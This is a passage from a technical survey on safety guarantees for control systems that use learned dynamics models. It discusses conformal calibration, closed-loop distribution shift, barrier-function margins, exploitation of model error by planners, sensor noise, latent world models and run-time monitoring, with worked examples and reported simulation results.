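| 90% | 74% | 75% |
| 70% | 57% | 55% |
| 50% | 40% | 35% |

The failed premise therefore matters little when nearly all initial states pass. The corrected bound is slightly higher in that case, because it keeps the confidence separate instead of multiplying by 1 − δ. The failed premise matters more as fewer states pass. When the widened flowpipe from all of X₀ misses the unsafe set, as in the surrogate flowpipes of Hashemi and colleagues, every initial state passes, so neither the premise nor the sample of initial states is needed.

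### Certifying rare failures

A failure probability of 10 or 15 per cent is far too high for most safety-critical systems. Suppose the requirement is one failure in a million runs, at 95 per cent confidence. The formula that gave 59 trajectories in the previous section then gives the number of independent failure-free runs required:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 10⁻⁶) ≈ 2,996,000.

Three million ten-second runs take almost a year of continuous testing. If one run fails, the binomial bound that Dietrich and colleagues use for the holdout method requires about 4.7 million runs in total, and if two fail, about 6.3 million. Hoeffding's inequality requires far more samples at this scale. For the square root in the ReCORS bound to fall to 10⁻⁶, N, the number of initial states, would have to be about 1.8 trillion.

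The deterministic proof does not reduce the failure probability in the statistical bound. Suppose the flowpipe would miss the unsafe set even if every error were ten times the largest one recorded. A distribution-free argument cannot use that margin, because an unknown distribution may put all its remaining probability on errors a hundred times the largest recorded. With n calibration trajectories, the smallest average failure probability such an argument can guarantee is 1/(n + 1). Guaranteeing a lower one requires an assumption about the tail of the error distribution or a worst-case bound on the error.

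For one controller, one distribution and one unsafe set, counting failures can give a stronger guarantee than the composition. If none of the 1,000 calibration runs in a ReCORS experiment violated a limit, the holdout method would bound the failure rate at 0.3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, whereas the published formula gives a bound of about 17 per cent. Unlike the failure count, the error radii remain usable if the unsafe set changes after the recordings, and checking another initial state takes a computation instead of a run of the plant. Using the radii with a different controller requires further conditions, which the next section examines.

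### When 95 per cent is enough

A guarantee of "safe with probability 95 per cent" applies to a random run, not to every initial state. An operator who always starts in the unsafe corner of the earlier example will see every run fail, and anyone who searches for such a corner will also see failures. A proof for all initial states rules out both kinds of failure.

Coverage in every sufficiently large region of initial states is an intermediate guarantee that avoids the exponential sample numbers of the distance guarantee that Liu and colleagues studied. Barber and colleagues prove that average coverage of 1 − αβ gives coverage of at least 1 − α in every region that contains at least a share β of the distribution. For 95 per cent coverage in every region that holds at least 1 per cent of initial states, the average must be 99.95 per cent, which takes at least 1,999 calibration trajectories.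 They prove that no distribution-free method can do essentially better if the regions are arbitrary. If the engineer names 100 regions in advance and calibrates each separately, the minimum is 19 trajectories per region, or 1,900 in total.

The weaker statement can be enough if the initial states in use arise at random, as in the recordings, rather than by choice, and if the failure rate is acceptable for the number of runs planned. A sorting robot picking parcels off a conveyor belt meets these conditions if dropping a parcel does little harm. An aircraft's collision avoidance system does not, because one failure is catastrophic and pilots, traffic rules and other aircraft influence which encounters occur.

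An engineer can treat different sources of uncertainty differently. The camera-based work makes a worst-case claim about lighting and scenery, whose distribution is hard to sample, and a statistical claim about initial states, which are easy to record. The same division would suit a plant whose starting position is random but whose commands come from an unpredictable user. A flowpipe would cover all allowed commands, and a calibration set would cover the other sources of uncertainty. The model error would then have to stay within its bound under any commands the user gives, including those absent from the calibration runs.

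## How the controller changes the model error

The errors in a calibration set depend on which controller was running when the engineer recorded the data. Another controller may take the plant to states where the fitted model is less accurate, and the old threshold may then be too small. Closed-loop shift is the change in the distribution of states, and so of model error, caused by changing the controller.

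The problem becomes circular when the controller uses the error bound. The bound determines how the controller acts, the controller's actions determine which states the plant visits, and those states determine the error that the bound has to cover.

A worst-case bound ε on the model error over a validity domain D holds for every controller that keeps the plant in D, so it need not be recomputed for each such controller. A conformal bound is not guaranteed in general to hold under a new controller, although the open-loop scores of Huang and colleagues kept their coverage under new controllers on a simulated linear plant.

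### A controller with a margin for model error

A control barrier function is a function h of the state that is zero or positive on the safe set and negative outside it. The controller may use only inputs u that satisfy

∇h(x)·f̂(x, u) + γh(x) ≥ r‖∇h(x)‖,

where γ > 0 limits how fast the plant may approach the boundary and r is a margin for the model error. Among these inputs, the controller picks the one closest to the input it would otherwise use for its task. If the model error stays at or below r throughout a run, then ḣ ≥ −γh on the plant. It follows that h(x(t)) ≥ e^(−γt)h(x(0)), so a plant that starts in the safe set stays there.

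The argument needs r to cover the error only along the path the plant takes, which makes a conformal threshold an attractive choice for r. Hsu and Tsukamoto (2025) use one to build controllers for safety and stability in *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control*. But the conformal guarantee requires the calibration runs to use the same controller as the later runs. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* that nobody can build that controller until calibration has supplied r.

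### A margin that makes a safe plant unsafe

Their counterexample has one state variable. The fitted model is ẋ = u, the plant is ẋ = −(1 + x)u, and the safe set is x ≥ 0, so h(x) = x. Initial states are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The model error is −(2 + x)u.

During calibration the input is constant at −u₀, with u₀ > 0. The plant then follows ẋ = (1 + x)u₀, which gives

x(t) = (1 + x₀)e^(u₀t) − 1.

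The state only grows, so every calibration run is safe. The size of the model error, (2 + x)u₀, grows with x and is largest at the end of the run:

s = u₀(2 + x(T)) = u₀(1 + (1 + x₀)e^(u₀T)).

Because x₀ is uniform, s stays below its value at x₀ = 1 − α with probability 1 − α. With unlimited calibration data, the conformal margin is therefore

r = u₀(1 + (2 − α)e^(u₀T)).

For u₀ = 0.1, T = 1 and α = 0.1, this is 0.1 × (1 + 1.9 × 1.105), or about 0.31.

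The engineer now builds the robust controller with this margin. The condition on the input becomes u + γx ≥ r, and the allowed input closest to −u₀ is

u = max(−u₀, r − γx).

At x = 0 the controller applies u = 0.31. This moves the model's state away from the boundary at speed 0.31, but in the plant it gives ẋ = −0.31, so the state leaves the safe set at once.

Other initial states fail too. With γ = 0.1, the plant's velocity is −(1 + x)(0.31 − 0.1x), which is negative everywhere between 0 and 1. Integrating it gives the time the plant takes to reach the boundary from x₀:

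t = ln[(1 + x₀)r/(r − γx₀)]/(r + γ).

This is less than 1 for every x₀ below about 0.34.

| | Calibration input −0.1 | Robust controller, r = 0.31 |
|---|---|---|
| Plant's velocity at x = 0 | +0.1 | −0.31 |
| Largest model error in a run | 0.21 to 0.32 | at least 0.62 |
| Runs that leave the safe set by T = 1 | none | 34% |

The conformal margin should have limited unsafe runs to 10 per cent. But with the values Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use to illustrate the example, u₀ = 0.3, T = 2 and γ = 0.5, r is about 1.34 and every run becomes unsafe before time T.

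A larger margin does not help, because the model error at x = 0 is always 2r. With no margin, the controller's input would stay between −u₀ and 0, and the plant would be safe from every initial state. The example is extreme because the model has the sign of the input's effect wrong, but a milder version can occur whenever the error grows with the input and the controller uses stronger inputs near the boundary. A careful engineer would notice that the measured errors were more than twice the model's predicted speed of 0.1, but the conformal guarantee does not include this check.

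### Updating the controller with an allowance for shift

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues address this by updating the margin in episodes. In episode j, the plant runs under a controller with margin r_j, and the engineer computes a conformal threshold q_j from these runs. This threshold is valid for the current controller. To extend it to the next controller, they use adversarially robust conformal prediction, which adds to the threshold the largest amount by which a given disturbance, here the change of controller, could raise a score.

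Suppose that, from any initial state, switching controllers raises the largest model error in a run by at most M. If a run under the old controller has a score of at most q_j, the run from the same initial state under the new controller has a score of at most q_j + M. The initial states have the same distribution in both episodes, so q_j + M bounds the score under the new controller with the original probability.

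M depends on how much the controller changes, which in turn depends on the new margin. If a change of 1 in the margin can change the error by at most κ, the new margin has to satisfy

r_{j+1} ≥ q_j + κ|r_{j+1} − r_j|.

For κ < 1, the smallest solution is (q_j + κr_j)/(1 + κ) if q_j is below r_j, and (q_j − κr_j)/(1 − κ) otherwise. With r_j = 2, q_j = 1 and κ = 0.3, the new margin is about 1.23, of which 0.23 is the allowance for closed-loop shift.

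If κ is 1 or more and q_j exceeds r_j, no margin satisfies the inequality, so the engineer gets no certificate. This is the right outcome for the counterexample, where κ is at least 3 because the input changes one for one with the margin and, at x = 1, the error changes by 3 for each unit of input.

The value of κ has to come from assumptions about the plant. Let the plant's velocity change by at most Lₓ per unit of state and Lᵤ per unit of input, the model error by at most Eₓ and Eᵤ, and the controller's input by at most K per unit of state. With Λ = Lₓ + LᵤK, a Grönwall argument bounds the change in error per unit change of controller by

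β = Eᵤ + (Eₓ + EᵤK)(Lᵤ/Λ)(e^(ΛT) − 1),

and κ is β times the controller's sensitivity to the margin. If Lₓ, Lᵤ and K are 1 and both error constants are 0.1, β is 0.74 for T = 1 and about 2,200 for T = 5. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest estimating β from data when the formula is too loose. As with the Lipschitz constants discussed earlier, such an estimate is not an upper bound without further assumptions.

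The method also assumes that the plant is deterministic and that its trajectories stay in a known bounded region under every margin the algorithm might choose. Each update has its own confidence level, so the risk of at least one invalid margin grows with the number of updates.

### Three simulated case studies

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues compared their update with three simpler rules: no margin, a margin calibrated once, and a margin recalibrated in every episode without the allowance. One task was to balance a pendulum using a learned polynomial model. Another was to steer a point through a maze of 17 round obstacles, where the model error rotates the velocity near each obstacle. Both tasks used 200 calibration runs per episode and a coverage target of 90 per cent. The table gives the results of the final episode.

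| Margin | Pendulum: r | Pendulum: errors within r | Pendulum: stable runs | Maze: r | Maze: errors within r | Maze: safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | 36% | 0 | – | 26.2% |
| Calibrated once | 0.5271 | 98% | 100% | 2.246 | 66.8% | 100% |
| Recalibrated, no allowance | 0.5272 | 99% | 100% | 2.336 | 87.2% | 100% |
| Recalibrated with allowance | 0.5282 | 100% | 100% | 2.380 | 99.8% | 100% |

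The closed-loop shift hardly mattered on the pendulum. In the maze, both simpler margins missed the coverage target, although no run with either hit an obstacle. The maze results therefore confirm that the statistical guarantee can fail under this shift, but only in the constructed example did the failure make a plant unsafe. Each of the 19 updates in the maze had a 95 per cent confidence level, so adding up the risks guarantees only 5 per cent confidence that all of them were valid.

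The third task, flying a simulated quadcopter between columns, shows why the margin should not be too large. A large margin makes the drone brake sharply when it reaches forbidden areas, which increases the model error because the model ignores damping. With the initial margin of 2, the drones avoided the course. With a margin of 0.671, from a single calibration, they started the course but got stuck. Repeated updates made the margin small enough for the drones to complete the course without coming too close to the columns.

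The theorem guarantees that the margins converge if κ is below 1/3. The maze experiment used 0.3, but the pendulum used 0.8 and the quadcopter 0.6, so the theorem does not explain why the margins settled in those two. The paper lists κ as a setting of each experiment and does not calculate it from the plant's Lipschitz constants, so the experiments test the update rule more than the convergence guarantee.

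An engineer who can accept some unsafe test runs can instead fix the controller, including its margin, run it on the plant, and apply the holdout method to the runs in which the model error exceeds the margin. This is simpler and needs no Lipschitz constants, but the update rule gives each new controller a guarantee before it runs.

### When other agents react

The same circular dependence arises when the uncertain part of the system is other people or vehicles. A pedestrian walks differently in front of a car that slows down, so a plan based on recorded pedestrian behaviour can change the behaviour it relies on.

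Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, developed the update with an allowance for this setting. The car keeps a given distance (the radius) from the pedestrian's predicted path, and the radius is updated every episode. Unlike the later method, this one needs an initial radius already known to be safe.

In a simulation, the predictor ignored that the pedestrian moves away from the car. A radius of about 0.54, calibrated without interaction, covered almost none of the pedestrian's actual paths. Recalibrating without the allowance also gave coverage near zero in the early episodes, and coverage recovered only once the radius had settled. With the allowance, coverage met the 90 per cent target throughout, and the radius shrank to about 0.78. In a second test, with one drone flying among five others, the radius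 shrank from 8 metres to about 1. All the rules avoided collisions in that test, which the paper attributes to the other drones' training in collision avoidance.

Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, also recalibrate repeatedly, but without an allowance. They move the threshold part of the way towards each new value and stop when it hardly changes. Their guarantee applies only at the fixed point, where the controller produces the same distribution that the engineer used to calibrate it. The guarantee does not cover the controllers used before that point.

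Binny and Dixit's simulations show that closed-loop shift can make a single calibration either too cautious or too optimistic. With two vehicles and an allowed miss rate of 15 per cent, the sets from one calibration missed only 0.3 per cent of positions. They were so large that the vehicles sometimes blocked each other, and 90.5 per cent of runs succeeded. Repeated calibration raised the success rate to 96.5 per cent. With three vehicles, all using such sets, a single calibration gave a miss rate of 40.4 per cent against a target of 10 per cent. Repeated calibration lowered it to 11.0 per cent, or 7.1 per cent when the predictor was also retrained in each round. Without retraining, the sets began to change again after further rounds, so the fixed point was unstable.

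### Assuming a limit on the shift

Another approach is to assume that the new distribution of trajectories is close to the old one, as Hashemi and colleagues do in their 2024 method for systems whose simulator differs from reality. They measure closeness by total variation, the largest difference between two distributions' probabilities for the same event. If the total variation is at most τ, a set that covers 95 per cent of simulated trajectories covers at least 95 per cent minus τ of real ones, which is at least 80 per cent when τ = 0.15.

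They tested the correction by increasing the noise in simulated systems. The table gives the share of runs whose error stayed below the threshold.

| System | τ assumed | Target | Corrected threshold | Uncorrected threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter, noise covariance × 1.8 | 0.15 | 80% | 88.6% | 70.9% |
| Quadcopter, noise covariance × 2.2 | 0.25 | 70% | 80.5% | 49.6% |
| Van der Pol oscillator, time-reversed | 0.225 | 77% | 95.9% | 55.7% |

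The quadcopter's flowpipes contained every test trajectory even without the correction, because the flowpipe computation already over-approximated the reachable set. For the oscillator, the uncorrected flowpipe contained only 56.5 per cent of test trajectories.

Hashemi and colleagues used 300,000 trajectories from the changed system to check τ. An engineer with that many trajectories could calibrate on them directly, so anyone who needs τ will usually have to assume it. *When Environments Shift* (2026) also plans for a distribution that differs from that of the calibration data. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues object that methods of this kind require exact knowledge of the set of possible distributions.

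Total variation can be small when the allowance M is large, and vice versa. If a new controller adds 0.02 to every error and the old errors all lay between 0.30 and 0.31, M is only 0.02, but the old and new errors do not overlap, so the total variation is 1 and the bound based on τ is useless. If the new controller leaves 95 per cent of runs unchanged and makes the errors in the rest a hundred times larger, the total variation is at most 0.05, but M is very large. The total variation is also 1 in the one-state counterexample, because the old and new errors do not overlap.

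Other methods give more weight to calibration runs that are more likely under the new controller. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that these weights are hard to compute in high dimensions, which has limited their practical use. Weighting also cannot make up for missing data, as in the counterexample, where no calibration run used a positive input.

### How optimisers exploit model error

Closed-loop shift is especially severe when a planner uses the fitted model to search for the best plan, because the search favours both good plans and plans that the model scores too highly.

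Suppose a planner compares 1,000 plans that are equally good on the plant, and the model's predictions of their value have independent, zero-mean normal errors with the same standard deviation. The plan that looks best is the one the model overrates most, on average by 3.24 standard deviations. An upper bound of 1.64 standard deviations on the overrating holds for a randomly chosen plan with 95 per cent probability. It holds for the planner's choice only if it holds for all 1,000 plans, which has probability 0.95¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁻²³.

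In practice, some plans really are better than others. If their true values vary as much as the errors do, the chosen plan is on average 2.3 standard deviations better than a typical plan, and the model overestimates its value by another 2.3. Searching therefore helps, but the result is much worse than predicted. Similar plans tend to have similar errors, so searching 1,000 variations on one plan produces less overestimation than searching 1,000 independent plans.

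Researchers in model-based reinforcement learning, where an agent learns a model and uses it to choose or improve its behaviour, call this model exploitation. *RENEW* (2026) traces the practice of training on simulated experience to Sutton in 1991, and cites Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) and Janner and colleagues (2019) for the exploitation problem. The planners that Chou and colleagues tested without a trusted domain failed partly because of model exploitation.

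*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) measures how often further optimisation against the model makes the real outcome worse within a single search. It runs the plan from every iteration of the search in the real environment and counts the problems that an intermediate plan solves but the final plan fails. The tests used published models that predict in a compressed state and two common planners that sample many action sequences and concentrate on the best ones. Limiting the actions to a fixed range removed only some of the failures.

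*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that exploitation is inevitable when the set of possible policies is rich enough. For example, suppose a policy is a single throttle setting, the best setting is 0.5 on the plant and 0.6 in the model, and performance falls steadily on either side of each optimum. The model then ranks any two settings between 0.5 and 0.6 in the wrong order. The paper defines exploitation as either present or absent, so the result does not determine how much the error reduces performance, which may be very little.

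### Pessimism and staying near the data

One remedy is a pessimistic planner, which subtracts a penalty for model uncertainty from the predicted value of each plan. A common measure of uncertainty is the disagreement between several models trained on the same data. Suppose the predicted value is 1.0 for plan A, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and 1.5 for plan B, with a standard deviation of 0.4. After subtracting two standard deviations, A scores 0.9 and B scores 0.7, so the planner chooses A. If both predictions were right, choosing A loses 0.5 in value.

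When all the plans are equally uncertain, the penalty lowers their predicted values equally and does not change which one the planner chooses. For 95 per cent confidence, the penalty must be about 3.9 standard deviations when the planner searches 1,000 plans, compared with 1.64 for a single plan. The uncertainty estimate can also be wrong. Models trained on the same data may agree on a false prediction, and a plan that relies on it then gets no penalty.

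The other main remedy is to keep the plant near the recorded data, as in the trusted domains of Knuth, Chou and their colleagues. An error bound that holds everywhere in the domain also holds for whichever plan the search selects, so it needs no correction for the number of plans. However, the planner cannot use better behaviour outside the domain. Comparing fewer plans also means missing better ones. In the example where true values and errors vary equally, searching 10 plans instead of 1,000 reduces the overrating from 2.3 to 1.1 standard deviations, but it reduces the real improvement by the same amount.

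To extend the domain, the engineer has to collect data outside it, as ReCORS does in simulation while it trains its controller. On a physical plant, those runs would visit states that no bound covers yet.

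## Measurement noise, hidden states and learned latent states

Most of the bounds so far compare the fitted model with recorded states, as if the sensors measured the plant's whole state exactly. Real sensors add noise and usually miss some state variables. If the only sensor is a camera, a neural network may have to learn what the state variables are.

### Noise in the training data

An engineer can estimate a velocity by dividing the difference between two position readings by the time between them. If each reading may be off by 0.01 and the readings are 0.01 seconds apart, the estimated velocity can be off by 0.02/0.01 = 2. A wider spacing reduces this error but averages over changes in velocity between the readings. If the velocity changes by at most 1 per second, readings h seconds apart give the velocity at the first reading to within 0.02/h + h/2. The best spacing is 0.2 seconds, and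 the estimate can still be off by 0.2.

Noise can also bias a fit in a way that more data do not correct. Suppose the plant is ẋ = 0.5x, which moves away from 0. The recorded states have mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, and each reading has independent noise with standard deviation 0.01. An engineer computes velocities from readings 0.01 seconds apart and fits ẋ = ax by least squares. A reading that is too high makes the state look larger and the velocity that follows look smaller, because the next reading is not too high on average. With unlimited data, the fitted slope is

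a ≈ (0.5 × 0.1² − 0.01²/0.01)/(0.1² + 0.01²) ≈ −0.5,

so the fitted model is stable and the plant is not.

The usual loss for neural ODEs avoids this division because it compares whole predicted trajectories with the readings. However, each prediction starts from a noisy initial reading, and that error can grow exponentially along the trajectory. *A Weak Penalty Neural ODE for Learning Chaotic Dynamics* (2025) adds a penalty that filters the noise. It uses the weak form of the differential equation, which comes from multiplying both sides by a smooth function φ that is zero at both ends of a time window, and integrating by parts:

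−∫ φ̇(t) x(t) dt = ∫ φ(t) f̂(x(t)) dt.

The derivative now applies to φ, which the engineer knows exactly, and the integrals average the noise. Some bias remains if f̂ is curved. For example, if f̂(x) = x², noise with variance σ² raises the average of f̂ by σ².

### Noise in the residuals

Even a perfect model has nonzero residuals, because its prediction starts from one noisy reading and the engineer compares it with another. Noise can also hide model error. If the initial reading is exact, the final one may be off by up to 0.01, and the residual is 0.03, then the plant's true state may be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.04 away from the prediction. A conformal threshold computed from such residuals bounds future readings, but safety depends on the plant's true state.

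A constant sensor error does not show up in the residuals. If a drone's sensor always overstates the distance to a wall by 0.1 metres, a model can fit the readings perfectly while the drone flies 0.1 metres closer to the wall than the model predicts. The engineer therefore needs another source of information about the sensor, such as a test against a more accurate instrument.

Huang and colleagues assume that this information is a known noise quantile, a number ν that the error of each reading exceeds with probability at most α_v. They calibrate the open-loop prediction error as before, using readings in place of states, and then enlarge the sets by ν twice. The initial set grows because the prediction starts from a reading that may lie ν outside X₀. The final sets grow because the plant may be ν away from its reading. With confidence 1 − δ over the calibration set, a new trajectory of N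 steps stays in the sets throughout with probability at least

1 − α − (N + 1)α_v.

The last term is a union bound over the N + 1 readings. With α = 0.05, α_v = 0.01 and 50 steps, the guaranteed probability is only 44 per cent. A long horizon therefore requires a much smaller α_v, or noise with a hard limit, for which α_v is zero.

Huang and colleagues tested the theorem on their simulated five-state linear system over five steps, with α = 0.04 and α_v = 0.01/6, for a guarantee of 95 per cent. They used three noise distributions with the same variance:

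| Measurement noise | Quantile ν |
|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.0020 |
| Gaussian | 0.0041 |
| Student-t, which has heavier tails | 0.0078 |

Every test state lay inside the sets, for all three distributions and all 20 calibration draws. The test was easy because the measurement noise had a standard deviation of only about 0.0012, compared with 0.01 for the disturbances acting on the plant, and because the noise was simulated, so its quantiles were known.

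### States that the sensors miss

A mass on a spring obeys ẋ₁ = x₂ and ẋ₂ = −x₁, where x₁ is its position and x₂ its velocity. Suppose the sensor measures only the position, and an engineer fits a model ẋ₁ = f̂(x₁). If the mass swings between −1 and 1, its velocity at x₁ = 0 is 1 in one direction and −1 in the other, so any value of f̂(0) is wrong by at least 1 for one of the directions. In general, if the plant's velocity at one measured state can take values across a range of width w, any model that uses only the measured state has a worst-case error of at least w/2 there.

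The least-squares fit is f̂ = 0, a model in which the mass never moves. Its error bound ε is 1, so the flowpipe widens by 1 per time unit in each direction and soon contains far more than the mass can reach. More recordings or a larger network would not reduce ε.

Two readings taken a time τ apart do determine the velocity of the mass:

x₂(t) = (x₁(t) cos τ − x₁(t − τ))/sin τ.

A model that takes both readings as inputs can therefore be exact. Engineers call such past readings delay coordinates. The choice of τ matters when there is noise. If each reading may be off by 0.01, the velocity estimate can be off by 2 when τ = 0.01, but only by 0.01 when τ is a quarter of the swing's period. However, any disturbance during the delay also distorts the estimate, and a longer delay leaves more time for one.

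Another remedy is to give the model extra state variables and learn their values in training. *Learning partially observed systems with neural Hamiltonian ordinary differential equations* (2026) trains a second network, an encoder, to estimate the hidden initial state from the first K readings, and builds the equations of energy-conserving mechanics into the model. *RTS Smoother-Guided Learning of Physics-Based Neural Differential Models* (2026) warns that learned encoders can be brittle when noise is strong or the sensors measure few of the states. It instead estimates the hidden states with a smoother, an algorithm that combines a model with the readings before and after each moment.

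Training does not determine the scale of a hidden variable. For the spring, a model with w = 2x₂ has the equations ẋ₁ = w/2 and ẇ = −2x₁ and predicts exactly the same positions. A proof that w stays between −1 and 1 means that the velocity stays between −0.5 and 0.5, but concluding this requires knowing the factor of 2.

Conformance relations are usually stated on outputs, partly because a model's internal variables can have any scale or meaning. Reachset and trace conformance, for example, compare only outputs. Lützow and colleagues say that with noisy data, all their guarantees refer to the measured quantities. A proof that the position reading stays below 1.2 therefore allows a true position of up to 1.2 plus the sensor error.

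### Planning from images with a physical state

An estimator with a proven error bound can connect sensor readings to the plant's physical state. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2022), in *Safe Output Feedback Motion Planning from Images*, use one to steer robots by camera. They assume the dynamics are known up to a bounded disturbance and the training images come with the true states. A neural network estimates the variables visible in a single image, such as a car's position and heading. An observer estimates the rest, such as the car's speed, by simulating the car as it drives and continually correcting the simulation towards the network's estimates.

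Let dₑ be the distance between the estimated and true states, and d_c the distance between the true and planned states. In simplified form, their bounds are

dₑ′ ≤ −λₑdₑ + p,
d_c′ ≤ −λ_c d_c + k dₑ + w.

The estimation error shrinks at rate λₑ and the tracking error at rate λ_c. The number p covers the network's error, sensor noise and disturbances, w covers disturbances to the motion, and k measures how much estimation error disturbs the controller. With λₑ = 2, λ_c = 1, k = 2, p = 0.1 and w = 0, the bound on the estimation error settles at 0.05 and the bound on the tracking error at 0.1.

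The bound on the network's error holds only in a trusted domain near the training data. Chou and colleagues estimate the bound's constants with extreme-value statistics, so the guarantee is probabilistic at best, as it was for their planner without cameras. In simulation, a car with a depth camera ended its runs at an average of 0.18 times its initial distance from the plan. The distance grew 17-fold when the planner ignored the trusted domain and 1.5-fold when it ignored the estimation error.

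The tube around the plan is in physical coordinates, so the planner can compare it directly with the positions of obstacles. The comparison is harder when the state is learned.

### Reachability in a learned latent space

A latent world model has an encoder that turns each image into a vector, the latent state, and a second network that predicts the next latent state from the current one and the robot's action. The vector's entries have no assigned meaning, and another training run may produce different entries that predict equally well. A reachable set of latent states doesn't correspond to any particular positions or speeds.

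Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, use such a model for failures that are hard to describe in equations, such as spilling sweets from an open bag. A classifier trained on labelled images gives each latent state z a value ℓ(z), which is negative for failures. For a world model f_z without randomness, the method then looks for a function V with

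V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), maxₐ V(f_z(z, a)) },

where a ranges over the robot's actions. If V(z) is negative, every sequence of actions leads to failure in the model. A safety filter checks each action that the robot's usual controller proposes. If the predicted next state has too low a value of V, the filter substitutes the action that keeps V highest.

Nakamura and colleagues' first experiment used a latent state of 544 numbers, too many to compute V exactly, so they approximated V by reinforcement learning. The result is not an enclosure, even for the latent model. To check the approximation, they used a simulated car with only three true state variables, for which they could compute the correct answer. Their image-based filter classified 97.6 per cent of states correctly, compared with 98.0 per cent for a filter with access to the true state. Of 250 initial states from which the car could be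 kept safe, the image-based filter kept it safe from 240 and the other filter from 246.

| Task | Failures without the filter | Failures with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated arm lifting a block from between two others | 36% of 50 runs | 20% of 50 runs |
| Real arm lifting an open bag of Skittles, unsafe controller | 11 of 15 runs | 4 of 15 runs |

Three of the four remaining spills on the real arm involved a single sweet. The filter also worked with Skittles bags of other colours, but it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bags, which were stiffer than the bags in the training data. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder encoded the new bags as similar to the training bags, while the prediction network had not been trained on how they move. They write that the method "currently lacks formal assurances", because the world model, the classifier and V may each be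 wrong.

### Carrying a latent guarantee over to the plant

In *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025) call a guarantee about the latent model alone "not immediately useful", but prove that it carries over to the plant under two conditions. First, at every plant state in the domain, the encoded motion of the plant must differ from the latent model's prediction by at most γ, which plays the role of ε. Second, the encoder must map every unsafe plant state to a point outside the latent safe set. Suppose a barrier function on the latent space has Lipschitz constant L and, under the latent model, falls towards zero at a rate of at most α. The plant is then safe if the latent safe set contains all points where the barrier is at least −Lγ/α. With L = 1, γ = 0.1 and α = 2, the margin Lγ/α is 0.05. As with ε, a finite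 set of images cannot prove either condition.

The second condition can fail even when γ is zero. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, construct a plant with

ẋ₁ = u, ẋ₂ = x₁ − ax₂,

which is safe while 1 − x₁ − 0.5x₂ is at least zero. The encoder keeps only z = x₁, so the latent model ż = u is exact. Suppose the plant starts at x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0 with zero input. The latent barrier 1 − z then stays at 0.5 forever, while x₂ approaches 0.5/a. For a = 0.8 the true safety value never falls below 0.19. For a = 0.25, x₂ approaches 2 and the safety value falls to −0.5, so the plant becomes unsafe. If a is negative, x₂ grows without limit, and Mootz and colleagues prove that no function of z can certify safety. A monitor that watches the latent prediction error would not detect the failure either, since that error is always zero.

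When the hidden variables settle on their own, a guarantee is possible with a second margin, which Mootz and colleagues call the fibre defect. For each latent state, this is the largest drop in true safety from a chosen reference state to any reachable plant state that shares that latent state. The true safety value then stays above −(Lγ/α + D), where D is the largest fibre defect.

They estimated both margins for 60 small encoders of a simulated pole on a cart, where safety depends on the cart's position. Half of the encoders had an extra training term that kept this position recoverable from the latent state. Their average latent-model error was higher than that of the other encoders (1.29 against 0.96), but their median D was 0.03 instead of 0.80. After accounting for both margins, 29 of these 30 encoders still had a region where the estimated bound implied safety. None of the 29 encoders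 that were trained without the term and passed a driving test had such a region. Because the estimates come from samples, they can reveal a bad encoder but don't prove that an encoder is good.

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) found the same problem on a real robot in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* Their robot arm had to lift a pan of wax off a hotplate before it overheated. A filter trained on colour images failed in 17 of 20 trials, while one that also used an infrared camera succeeded every time. The weakness hardly showed in a classifier's accuracy on held-out data, which was 87 per cent for colour images and 97 per cent for infrared. Kim and colleagues therefore estimated how much of the uncertainty about safety each kind of image removes, and got 22 per cent for colour and 80 per cent for infrared. They also found that using infrared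 data only in training can make a filter that runs on colour images safer, though more cautious.

Conformal calibration can limit how often a filter accepts an unsafe action, whatever the encoder, provided that new unsafe actions resemble the calibration ones. With a poor encoder, however, the calibrated filter also rejects many safe actions. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) measures this effect by grouping recorded actions into cells of similar latent states and actions. The overlap is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains an unsafe one. A filter that makes one decision per cell must reject at least that share of safe actions to reject every recorded unsafe action. In a visual navigation task, a separate encoder trained only on safety labels had a lower overlap than the world model's own encoder, whether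 or not that encoder was also trained on safety labels, and its filter rejected the fewest safe actions. A separate encoder can recover information that the world model's encoder discarded, but not information missing from the images, such as the temperature of wax that has not visibly melted.

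## Checking the model at run time and switching to a fallback controller

Every bound so far depends on an assumption that may fail once the plant is in use, so an engineer can also check the model at run time. At each reading, a monitor compares the measured state with the fitted model's prediction from the previous reading. If they differ by more than the proof assumed, a fallback controller takes over.

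Suppose that readings are exact and come every h seconds, and let Φ(x, u) be the state the fitted model predicts h seconds after x under input u. Before the run, the engineer proves that no sequence of states reaches the unsafe set as long as

‖xₖ₊₁ − Φ(xₖ, uₖ)‖ ≤ ρ

at every step. For an error bound ε and a short h, ρ is about εh. While every residual stays at or below ρ, the measured states form such a sequence, so the plant has been safe at every reading so far. This holds for any true dynamics f and needs no assumption about states the plant does not visit. But it covers only the past. The first reading that breaks the bound may already lie in the unsafe set.

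### The Simplex architecture

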